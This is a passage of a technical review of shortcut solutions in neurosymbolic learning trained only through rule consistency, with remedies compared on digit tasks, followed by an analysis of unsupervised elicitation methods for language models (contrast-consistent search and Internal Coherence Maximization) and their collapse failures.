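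These counts describe what alignment would achieve if the final network matched the frequencies exactly. The formula changes the probabilities used to choose pseudo-labels, but the network's own predictions may still be unbalanced.

### Equal frequencies are wrong for addition

When the true frequencies are unknown, Jia and colleagues recommend assuming that all symbols are equally common. That assumption is far off for decimal addition, where it gives every digit a share of 10% but the true shares are 21.25% for 0, 18.75% for 1 and 7.5% for each other digit.

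A network that predicted every symbol exactly equally often would have to misread 0s making up at least 11.25% of all pictures and 1s making up at least 8.75%, so its accuracy could be at most 80%. Requiring exactly equal frequencies therefore rules out the correct map as well as the all-zero one, and no map would satisfy both this requirement and the consistency check.

Jia and colleagues treat the assumption as a temporary aid that spreads out the predictions early in training. They expect the network to settle on the true frequencies after they remove the assumption. This is plausible for addition, because a network that already reads most digits correctly gets mostly correct pseudo-labels without it. But removing the assumption makes the all-zero solution acceptable again, so the timing could matter. They don't say when they removed it or which frequencies they used in each experiment.

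For addition, the trainer can calculate how often each digit should appear by listing the 100 valid equations and counting the digits. This assumes that every pair of addends is equally common, so it is less reliable for equations collected from, say, shop receipts, where some sums are much more common than others. A small labelled sample, like the one ReMixMatch uses, would then give a better estimate.

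It may be best to start with equal frequencies, which do not initially favor 0+0=00, and then switch to the true frequencies, which allow the correct final answer. Jia and colleagues propose removing the adjustment instead of switching to the true frequencies.

### Balancing within a single equation

Verification Learning's formula sums over the *l* positions of one sequence, which is only four pictures for addition, whereas ReMixMatch averages over 128 batches. Four pictures can't contain ten digits in their usual proportions, so a correct reading of a single equation will often look unbalanced.

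The worst case is a true 0+0=00. Suppose the network assigns a 98.2% probability to 0 for three of the zeros and 93.4% for the last, untidy one. It gives the untidy picture a 5% chance of being a 6 and a 0.2% chance of being each remaining possibility. With equal expected frequencies, the formula changes the ranking as follows.

| Reading | Score before alignment | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|
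| 0+0=00 | 0.88 | 0.00010 |
| 2+4=06 | 0.0000002 | 0.00036 |

The network is right and fairly certain, but the pseudo-label becomes an equation such as 2+4=06. The formula divides each picture's score for 0 by the high average score for 0 in this equation, which cancels nearly all the evidence for 0. A slight resemblance to a 6 stands out because no other picture shares it.

This happens because the aligned score of 0+0=00 can never exceed *P*₀⁴, and it reaches that value only if the network gives 0 the same probability in all four pictures. With equal frequencies, this limit is 0.0001, whereas a reading with four different digits can reach 0.0256. The formula therefore heavily penalizes the all-zero reading, even when it is correct. Using the true frequencies reduces the penalty, and in this example 0+0=00 would remain the pseudo-label.

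In decimal addition, the damage should be small, because only one equation in a hundred is 0+0=00 and the other equations contain 81 of the 85 zeros in the full set. In base 2, one equation in four is 0+0=00. Balancing over a large batch would avoid the problem, because a few equations full of zeros would barely affect the average. A moderate batch would still add some noise. For example, 128 pictures should include about ten 6s on average, but the number typically varies by about three.

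The experiments may not have used the formula as printed. The published conference version of the paper has the same sum over positions, and the slides from Jia's presentation contain no formula for the alignment. The released code would show whether the program balances each equation separately or a whole batch. Verification Learning read every digit correctly in base 2, where balancing each equation separately should do the most harm, but the results are not conclusive.

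### Symbols that are equally common

Frequencies can distinguish two symbols only if one appears more often than the other. They therefore don't help with solved Sudoku grids, where every digit appears equally often, or with the rule that two binary digits must differ, since every valid pair contains one 0 and one 1.

When frequencies differ, they can exclude relabellings that the rule allows. The earlier rule that exactly one of two pictures shows a 0 allows 1 and 2 to be swapped. Exact alignment excludes this swap if 30% of all pictures show a 1 and 20% show a 2, but not if each makes up 25%. In general, a relabelling remains possible if it preserves the verifier's answer on every valid sequence and gives each symbol the name of an equally common one.

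Addition is a favourable case, because the digits from 2 to 9 are equally common but the rule tells them apart.

The sequence statistics used by Chen and colleagues can sometimes distinguish symbols that frequencies alone can't. If two letters are equally common but one usually follows a Q, swapping them would produce improbable pairs. This doesn't help with Sudoku unless some grids are more common than the same grids with their digits renamed. A pendulum is similarly ambiguous, because the mirror image of a realistic swing is also realistic. A discriminator given only simulated swings for comparison can't detect whether the network has swapped left and right.

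### No published test without alignment

Every version of Verification Learning that Jia and colleagues tested uses alignment. No published experiment removes it, so its contribution is unknown. There is also no published comparison of equal and true frequencies, or of balancing one equation and balancing a batch.

The most suggestive evidence comes from string matching. Every constant answer satisfies the verifier in that task, so without alignment nothing in the training signal penalises collapse. Abductive learning also trains on the best valid sequence but has no alignment step, and both versions of it scored what a constant answer would get.

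| Number of symbols | Ground ABL and WSABL (%) | Verification Learning, independent score (%) | Verification Learning, combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.68 | 65.95 | 66.27 |
| 7 | 14.28 | 42.50 | 73.25 |
| 8 | 12.35 | 73.97 | 98.22 |
| 9 | 11.03 | 97.38 | 70.35 |
| 10 | 10.02 | 96.67 | 97.08 |

Verification Learning clearly avoided a constant answer in all ten cases. Alignment is the most obvious reason, but the methods also differ in other ways, including how they score and search for valid sequences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

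Avoiding collapse was not always enough to learn the symbols. Several of the lower scores are close to simple fractions. With the independent score, they are near four symbols out of six, three out of seven and six out of eight. This would happen if the network read some symbols correctly and consistently confused the others. The symbols in this task are about equally common, so alignment wouldn't penalise this confusion. A confusion matrix would show whether it occurred.

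Sansone and Manhaeve's success on addition with three unlabelled pictures is related evidence, because one of the objectives they added to the rule encourages balanced predictions. But the other objectives also taught the network about the pictures, so balance alone may not have been enough.

The missing experiment would be quick to run, since training Verification Learning on decimal addition took about two minutes. An experimenter could train it from many random starts with no alignment, with alignment to equal frequencies, and with alignment to the true frequencies, then repeat the two aligned conditions with averages taken over a batch. Recording the predicted digit frequencies as well as the accuracy would show which runs collapsed and which failed in some other way. If most runs without alignment ended in all zeros and most runs with it didn't, that would establish that alignment prevents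 collapse. If the runs without alignment also learned the digits, some other part of the method would be responsible.

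## Preventing shortcuts with more rules, a few labels or a different model

In addition tasks, matching symbol frequencies can prevent the network from mapping every input to zero, but the trainer has to know the frequencies, and the method can't distinguish between two symbols that are equally common. Other remedies supply more information about the symbols or restrict what the network can compute. Several that look sufficient in theory have failed in training.

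### Labels for the final answer

One way to add information is to label the answer, such as the 17 in 9+8=17. This rules out every constant solution once the data contain two different answers. But every equation needs a label, and mergers and relabellings can remain.

Marconato and colleagues prove how many shortcuts remain under two conditions: each input determines its true symbols, and the true symbols determine the answer. Write *g* for a combination of true symbols, α(*g*) for the network's reading of it, and β for the function that computes the answer. Training on answers alone then reaches its optimum at every map that satisfies

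$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for all combinations *g* in the data. The correct map always satisfies this condition. If the network can also carry out another map that satisfies it, no number of labelled answers can show which of the two it has learned. Labels for the final answer therefore can't identify the symbols in general.

The paper's example has three binary digits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Each answer fits four of the eight combinations. A network that reads all three digits together can turn each combination into any of the four with the same answer, so 4⁸ = 65,536 maps pass the consistency check even if the data include every combination. For such a network, labelled answers identify the symbols only if every combination has a different answer, which makes the answer a complete label.

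A network that reads each digit separately, using the same map each time, has far fewer ways to fit the answers. Three 0s have an even sum, so it has to read 0 as 0. Two 0s and a 1 have an odd sum, so it has to read 1 as 1. In Marconato and colleagues' experiment on this task, every joint network that fitted the answers had learned a shortcut, and none of the separate ones had.

Processing each object separately takes little extra work if the trainer can split the input into objects, which is easy for a row of digits but hard for a street scene. It removes only shortcuts that depend on a picture's position or on the other pictures. In unlabelled addition, it rules out fixed outputs such as 1+2=03 but still lets the network read every picture as 0.

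### Adding rules until one map remains

Takemura and colleagues propose an algorithm for repairing rules that allow shortcuts. A solver first lists the maps that pass the consistency check. The algorithm picks any shortcut from the list, finds a symbol that the shortcut misreads, and adds a constraint that fixes this symbol to its correct reading. It repeats these steps, starting with the solver, until only the correct map is left.

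Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3 and the labelled equations are 0+3=3 and 1+2=3. Eight one-to-one maps pass the consistency check. Fixing the reading of 1 also fixes 2, because the two must add up to 3. That leaves the correct map and one that swaps 0 with 3, and fixing 0 rules out the swap.

The paper proves that the algorithm needs no more rounds than there are shortcuts. The same argument gives a tighter limit of one constraint per symbol, because once a constraint fixes a symbol, no later shortcut can misread it.

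In the experiments, one or two constraints repaired each of four tasks involving digits. Larger tasks needed many more. BDD-OIA, the driving task, took 21 constraints to fix all 21 observations, and a reduced version of Kandinsky, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, took eight to fix all eight symbols.

The algorithm also failed on two tasks within 100 rounds, and a variant that chose symbols at random failed on one of them too. The two tasks have 8 and 21 symbols, so the algorithm as described would have fixed every symbol after at most 21 rounds. This rules out the explanation from Takemura and colleagues, who connect the harder of these failures to their proof that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case). A fault in the program or in the encoding of the tasks seems more likely.

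A verifier receives only predictions, so it also can't check a constraint such as "a 1 is a 1". The constraint identifies the missing information, but to enforce it, a person still has to supply a labelled picture of a 1 or a new equation with the same effect.

### When training misses the only solution

Takemura and Inoue added equations step by step to MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4. The original four labelled equations, 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6, allow three maps. Adding 0+2=2 leaves only the correct one, because the network already has to read 0 as 0 and so must now read 2 as 2. The other sums then determine 3 and 4. In theory, any further equation is redundant.

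The table shows the percentage of digits that each method read correctly, averaged over ten runs. Takemura and Inoue gave NeurASP the rules in two forms, one that lists the allowed pairs of digits and one that uses arithmetic.

| Method | Original 4 | With 0+2=2 | With 0+2=2 and 0+3=3 | With 0+2=2 and 0+4=4 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maps that pass* | *3* | *1* | *1* | *1* | *1* |
| NeurASP, listed pairs | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
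| NeurASP, arithmetic | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Matrix encoding | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Logic tensor networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both shortcuts in the original task read 0 and 1 correctly and misread 2, 3 and 4. In the standard MNIST test set, 0s and 1s make up 41.2% of the pictures of these five digits. The scores near 41% therefore suggest that NeurASP and the matrix encoding learned a shortcut in nearly every run.

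The arithmetic version of NeurASP gives the clearest evidence that a unique solution isn't enough. With 0+2=2 in the data, only the correct map passes the consistency check, but the score stayed at 41.1%. The same method with the same settings exceeded 99% after Takemura and Inoue added 0+4=4. The matrix encoding reached 99.5% only with all seven equations. A logically redundant equation can still help because it gives training a more direct signal. For example, 0+4=4 tests whether the network reads a 4 correctly alongside a 0 it already recognises.

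The jump to 97.4% in the other version of NeurASP may have a simpler cause. Its printed rules for the original task leave out some pairs with the right sum. For a sum of 1, they include 0+1 but not 1+0. If the rule for a sum of 2 likewise lists only 0+2, it effectively labels the 2. The printed rules for the matrix encoding list only the intended pair, such as 2 and 3 for a sum of 5. Rules like that would label every picture, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 41.1% on the original task. The program may therefore have used different rules from the printed ones.

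DeepProbLog's 0.2% is too low to come from a shortcut. Each of the two shortcuts in the original task scores about 41%, the correct map would score close to 100%, and even always answering with the same digit from 0 to 4 scores at least 19%. (Logic tensor networks match the score for always answering 0 or always answering 4.) Van Krieken and colleagues measured 42.76% for DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, about what a shortcut would score, so the 0.2% more likely reflects a fault in this setup than a limit of the method.

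### One labelled picture of a 1

In unlabelled addition, one labelled picture of any digit except 0 rules out the all-zero map. Labelling a picture drawn at random from decimal equations is enough to do this 78.75% of the time. If the network gives a picture labelled 1 a probability of 0.0001 of being a 1, the label adds about 9.2 to the loss.

This reasoning assumes that the network reads every picture of a 1 the same way. A large network could instead memorise the labelled picture, read it as a 1 and continue to read every other picture as 0. If the labelled picture doesn't appear in any equation, that network has zero loss on both the label and the equations. One label is enough to determine which map is correct, but it may not change what the network learns.

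Other rules need more labels. Solved Sudoku grids need eight, because with only seven digits labeled, the other two could still be swapped. Takemura and colleagues choose which symbols to label by listing the maps that pass the check and counting how many different readings these maps give each true symbol. They request a label for the symbol with the most readings, discard every map that disagrees with the answer, and repeat. This method never needs more labels than there are shortcuts.

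To label a specific digit, such as a 4, someone first has to find a picture of it. Labelling randomly chosen pictures avoids this search and can be nearly as efficient. On MNIST-EvenOdd with labelled sums, the trainer needs labels for one even and one odd digit. If half the pictures show even digits, five randomly chosen pictures include both kinds about 94% of the time.

### Labels that were sufficient only on paper

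Marconato and colleagues tested symbol labels on MNIST-EvenOdd by labelling every 4 and every 9, which leaves only the correct map. They also tried adding two terms to the loss, a reconstruction term that trains the system to redraw its input from the predicted symbols and a balance term that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often. All the networks read each digit separately. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on digits.

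| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Balance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Reconstruction and balance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and balance | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

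No single addition solved the problem. With labels alone, DeepProbLog misread even the 4s and 9s, while semantic loss read those two digits correctly but misread others. Combining labels with a balance term worked well for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks, probably because the term kept the network from settling on a few digits before the labels could take effect.

The tuning may have made the labels less effective. Marconato and colleagues chose training settings first by accuracy on the sums, which can be high even when the network has learned a shortcut. For logic tensor networks, they found that the labels interfered with the rule and gave the labels a weight of only 0.01. The semantic loss version had a separate problem, because it used an extra layer to predict the sum and could learn to get the sum right from incorrect digits.

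On BDD-OIA, training DeepProbLog with labels for the observations raised its F1 score on the observations from 39.4% to 60.5%, while its score on the driving actions fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. A network trained only on the observation labels scored 60.3% on the observations. Part of the difficulty was that many scenes lacked annotations for the reasons to turn left.

### Comparing pictures with labelled examples

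Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get much more out of a few labels by changing how the network classifies. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each symbol, it averages the embeddings of the labelled pictures to form a prototype. It then classifies a new picture by its distance from the prototypes:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\lVert z - m_k\rVert^2}},$$

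where *z* is the embedding of picture *x*, and *m*ₖ is the prototype of symbol *k*. The rules still provide the loss for pictures without labels.

With one labelled picture per digit on MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes raised the F1 score on digits from 4% to 96% for DeepProbLog, from 4% to 98% for semantic loss, and from 5% to 95% for logic tensor networks. This took ten labels, whereas labelling every 4 and 9 in that data set takes roughly 3,400 if all the pairs are equally common. Spreading labels over all the symbols clearly helps, but it doesn't fully explain the improvement, because ordinary networks pre-trained on labelled pictures of all ten digits, including more than 150 altered copies, scored only 39% to 55%.

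Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the benefit of prototypes to the gradient. They show that each update depends on how close a picture is to each prototype, and argue that this doesn't happen in a standard network. But expanding the squared distance turns their classifier into an ordinary output layer with weights 2*m*ₖ and offsets −‖*m*ₖ‖², and the gradient of an ordinary output layer has the same form. The difference is that prototypes stay tied to labelled pictures, so training can't move them as freely as ordinary weights.

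That tie makes a shortcut harder to learn. To read unlabelled 7s as 0s, the network would have to embed them near the labelled 0 while keeping the labelled 7 somewhere else, even though all the 7s look similar. The network also can't collapse by giving every picture the same embedding. All the prototypes would then coincide, and every digit would get a probability of 10%. On unlabelled decimal addition, that gives a semantic loss of about 4.6 per equation instead of zero. This suggests that prototypes could work without labelled sums, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested only tasks with labelled answers.

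The advantage was smaller on Kand-Logic, another task about coloured shapes, where prototypes scored between 90% and 94% and ordinary pre-training did almost as well. The method also depends on having a label for every symbol. When one symbol had no label, that symbol's prototype started at a random point near the average of the others, and the score fell to between 64% and 73%. With two unlabelled symbols, the score was between 41% and 55%, still above the 22% to 25% for networks without prototypes.

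Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 scenes in BDD-OIA, and the F1 score rose from 8% to 16%. The standard deviation was 15 percentage points, so the gain is uncertain. A measure of collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. The F1 scores aren't comparable with the 39.4% that Marconato and colleagues measured for DeepProbLog without any remedy.

### Why reconstruction leaves relabellings

Reconstruction adds a second network, the decoder, which redraws the input from the predicted symbols. The decoder also receives style variables, meant to describe features such as the slant and thickness of the handwriting. If the first network maps both 2 and 4 to 3, the decoder gets the same symbol for both, and that symbol doesn't determine which digit to draw. Mergers and constant solutions therefore increase the reconstruction loss.

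Reconstruction can't rule out a relabelling, because a relabelling loses no information. If the network reads every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, the decoder can learn to draw a 3 whenever it receives the symbol 7. Reconstruction would therefore leave all 362,880 maps in Sudoku. It would leave only the correct map in unlabelled addition, where the only shortcut is a collapse.

Marconato and colleagues calculate that reconstruction reduces the number of ways a network that reads the whole input at once can map *n* readings with the same answer among themselves from *n*ⁿ to *n*!, because different readings must stay different. For addition with labelled sums, the total falls from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to about 10⁴⁹. This is still so many that reconstruction is a poor substitute for processing the parts of the input separately.

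How the decoder redraws the pictures also matters. On MNIST-EvenOdd, 36 maps satisfy the labelled sums. If the decoder redraws each picture from its own symbol, two maps remain: the correct one and the one that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. The decoder in the experiment redrew both pictures from both symbols, which leaves four maps by the same calculation. One of these maps both 0 and 8 to 4, but the decoder can still distinguish them by the other digit in the pair, because 0 appears only with 6, and 8 only with 2 or 4.

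Reconstruction alone nevertheless left the F1 score on digits at 0.1% or less. It also reduced the F1 score on sums from 85.1% to 79.8% for DeepProbLog and from 98.1% to 76.3% for logic tensor networks. The theory assumes that the style variables carry no information about which digit the picture shows, but the loss doesn't enforce this. If the style variables describe the whole shape of the digit, the decoder can redraw the picture without using the symbol. This may be why reconstruction failed here but helped in Chen and colleagues' cipher task, where the second model had to reconstruct the input from the predicted symbol.

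### Several tasks with the same symbols

Training one network on several tasks is equivalent to combining their rules, so a map has to satisfy all of them. Marconato and colleagues used three pairs of digits, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and labelled each with its sum, its product or both.

The sums allow one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The products rule it out, because the pair (0, 2) would become (1, 1), whose product is 1 instead of 0. The products alone allow the network to swap 1 with 3 and to read a 2 as anything, since the 2 appears only with a 0. The sums exclude both errors.

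| Labels | DeepProbLog, F1 on digits (%) | Semantic loss (%) | Logic tensor networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

This is one of the most effective remedies in the published experiments, and it needs no labels for individual digits. But it requires a second task that uses the same symbols and rules out the first task's shortcuts. For unlabelled addition, unlabelled multiplication would be a bad choice, because mapping every digit to 0 satisfies both (0+0=00 and 0×0=00). The strict sorting rule would exclude that map, since 0 isn't smaller than 0.

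### Changing which solution training reaches

Some remedies leave the set of passing maps unchanged and try to steer training towards the correct one. These include reducing the bias of the untrained network, the dual variables for if-then rules, and pre-trained features. Pre-trained features can make pictures of the same digit similar before training on the rule begins, but the results vary widely. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments, networks pre-trained on a few labelled pictures scored 90% or more on Kand-Logic but at most 55% on MNIST-EvenOdd.

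*Curriculum Abductive Learning* divides the rule base into parts and adds them one at a time, so the network has fewer candidate readings to choose from early in training. This should make wrong pseudo-labels less likely to reinforce themselves. In Gao and Jiang's experiment, temporarily changing the weights of the constraints corrected all 25 failed runs, which supports the general idea that the schedule matters.

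But staging can't exclude a shortcut that satisfies all the rules. In unlabelled addition, the all-zero map satisfies every equation, so it passes all the stages, whatever their order.

### The remedies compared

In the table, "removed" means that, in theory, the shortcut no longer passes. Training may still fail to find the correct solution. The row for known frequencies assumes that the network's predictions match them exactly.

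| Remedy | Constant solutions | Mergers | Relabellings | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | Removed if answers vary | Some remain | Some remain | One label per example |
| More rules or a second task | Removed if a new rule rejects them | Removed if a new rule rejects them | Removed if a new rule rejects them | Requires a suitable rule |
| Labels for selected symbols | Removed if well chosen | Removed if well chosen | Removed if well chosen | Failed without a balance term |
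| Prototypes | Removed if pictures cluster by symbol | Removed if pictures cluster by symbol | Removed if pictures cluster by symbol | At least one label per symbol; weak on driving scenes |
| Separate processing | All-zero map remains | Those using one shared map remain | Those using one shared map remain | Input must divide into objects |
| Reconstruction | Removed if style is separate | Mostly removed if style is separate | Remain | Needs a decoder; failed alone |
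| Known symbol frequencies | Removed | Removed for separate processing | Remain between equally common symbols | Frequencies must be known |
| Pre-training or staged rules | Remain | Remain | Remain | Can only make them less likely |

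## The same failure in language models trained on their own consistency

A language model can also learn without labels if training rewards it for giving consistent answers. The trainer asks it the same question many times, or asks about a statement and its negation, and checks whether the answers contradict each other.

A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal from text, so its first answers are often right, unlike those of an untrained digit reader. But agreement is a much weaker check than arithmetic. The only shortcut that satisfies the addition rule is reading every digit as zero, whereas a language model can pass an agreement check by giving the same answer every time, whatever that answer is.

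### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early method of this kind that looks for a model's knowledge in its activations instead of its output. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's activations for each statement and trains a probe on them, without changing the language model. The probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds an offset and converts the result into a probability that the statement is true.

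If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, the loss for one question is

$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies it, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which rewards confidence. The second term wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could call both statements false. With both terms, answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 per question. If a probe gives every statement the same probability, its lowest possible loss is 0.20, at a probability of 0.4.

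Another constant solution is to answer "Yes" to every question. This gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0, which is consistent and confident, so the loss is zero under both terms. Burns and colleagues prevent a linear probe from learning this by subtracting the average activation of all "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and doing the same for the "No" statements. The probe's average score before conversion to a probability then equals its offset in both groups. It can't score every "Yes" statement above zero and every "No" statement below zero, because the offset would have to be both positive and negative.

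The subtraction therefore does a similar job to the balancing terms used with digits, and has a similar drawback. If "Yes" were the right answer to every training question, the subtraction would exclude the correct probe as well.

The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two classes means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both assignments on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

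Averaged over ten data sets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. For one model, prompts containing wrong answers reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve as low a loss as truth does. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent across negations. But if *h* is any feature with values 0 and 1, setting *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1−*h* makes both terms of the loss zero. For *n* questions, 2ⁿ sets of answers therefore have the lowest possible loss, and only one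 of them is correct.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They took film reviews that the probe should classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended on its random starting weights.

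In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

They expect later methods to have the same problem, even with stricter consistency checks. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many kinds of people believe, and a set of false beliefs passes any consistency check as long as the beliefs agree with each other.

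Later work has mostly supported them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) trained CCS probes from 30 starting points on each of nine data sets, and found that the probes didn't reliably reach a good solution on every data set.

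Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several related methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One task was to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from the standard GSM8K dataset. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when extra punctuation was the distraction, and less than two when it was a change of grammatical tense. This suggests that the loss depends on how prominent the distracting feature is in the model's activations.

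When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, nearly every method agreed better with the statement's political leaning than with its correctness. The exceptions were ensembles of probes, which combine many directions in the activations. They helped on some tasks but weren't reliable across all of them.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. CCS did much worse when every training solution was correct, as the argument about subtraction predicts. But when every solution was wrong, it did at least as well as on balanced data. The argument doesn't explain this result, which also surprised the researchers.

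### Internal Coherence Maximization

Instead of training a probe, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses the language model to choose a whole set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from the others. For each item, the model sees all the other items with their labels and gives a probability to the item's own label. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

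$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled items}) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

Without the last term, collapse scores extremely well. If every example in the prompt has the label "True", the model predicts "True" for the next one with near certainty. If that probability is 0.99, the sum for 100 items is about −1, whereas a correct set of mixed labels, each predicted with probability 0.8, scores −22.

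The researchers supply simple rules for what counts as a contradiction. When the task is to compare two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct.

The search for labels works as follows.

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and correct any contradictions.
2. Pick another item and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the existing labels.
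3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two items and keep the best-scoring one.
4. Accept the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U*, accept it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

The search can return to earlier items and correct mistakes. It often got stuck in a poor solution when it started with random labels for all the items.

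Step 3 matters because the penalty in *U* can be too weak. Wen and colleagues usually start with α = 50. In the example above, if the 100 items form 50 contradictory pairs and the formula counts each pair twice, the penalty for labelling everything "True" lowers *U* only as much as a drop in the sum from −1 to −3 would. By the printed formula, the collapsed labels would still score much higher than the correct ones. This fits the paper's observation that maximising *U* without step 3 left many contradictions.

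The rules also differ in how well they exclude collapse. Requiring opposite labels for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" excludes both constant solutions. The rule for maths problems excludes only labelling every solution "True", because labelling every solution "False" never marks two different answers as correct.

Without the rules, the labels almost always collapsed to a single value on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, collapse was rare and accuracy fell only moderately.

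### Results and limits of ICM

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with models trained on human or benchmark labels. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Task | ICM | Training with labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judging solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human label per item) | 53.0 |
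| Author's gender from a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 | Not reported |

On the last task, human judges were right only about 60% of the time, so the model's knowledge was better than any labels they could have supplied.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, and used that to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant matched one trained with human labels on average. It was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and coding. (The first announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, described a similar experiment with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

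ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. In a task built to show this, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include mentioning the sun.

The paper's small example shows how much the method depends on the model's prior knowledge. It has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rules allow four of the 16 possible labellings, including the correct one and one with every label reversed. Only the model's existing understanding of "harmless" favours the correct labelling over the fully reversed one.

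*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this point theoretically. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over possible behaviours and describes the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

### Follow-up tests of ICM

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of ICM matter. It replaces ICM with a simpler procedure that feeds the model's predictions back as examples and enforces the rules after each round. This procedure closed 83% to 100% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. High scores on these tasks are therefore weaker evidence for ICM than they first appear.

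They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. They suggest that a stray space at the end of the prompt may have reduced performance, but they couldn't rerun ICM without it because of the reproduction problems.

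The TruthfulQA result also has a problem similar to the leak in SATNet. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that data set uses the true labels. Two answers to the same question must have the same predicted label if their true labels match, and opposite labels otherwise. If the model recognises one answer as obviously false, the rule determines the correct labels for the others. The leak probably doesn't account for the whole result, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

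With about 2,000 training items, the simple methods nearly matched training on true labels. With about 30,000, training on true labels improved results by about ten more percentage points, while the simple methods mostly stopped improving, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes over the data. Generating one set of labels at the start, instead of new ones during training, prevented the collapse but didn't improve on the results from the smaller training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size.

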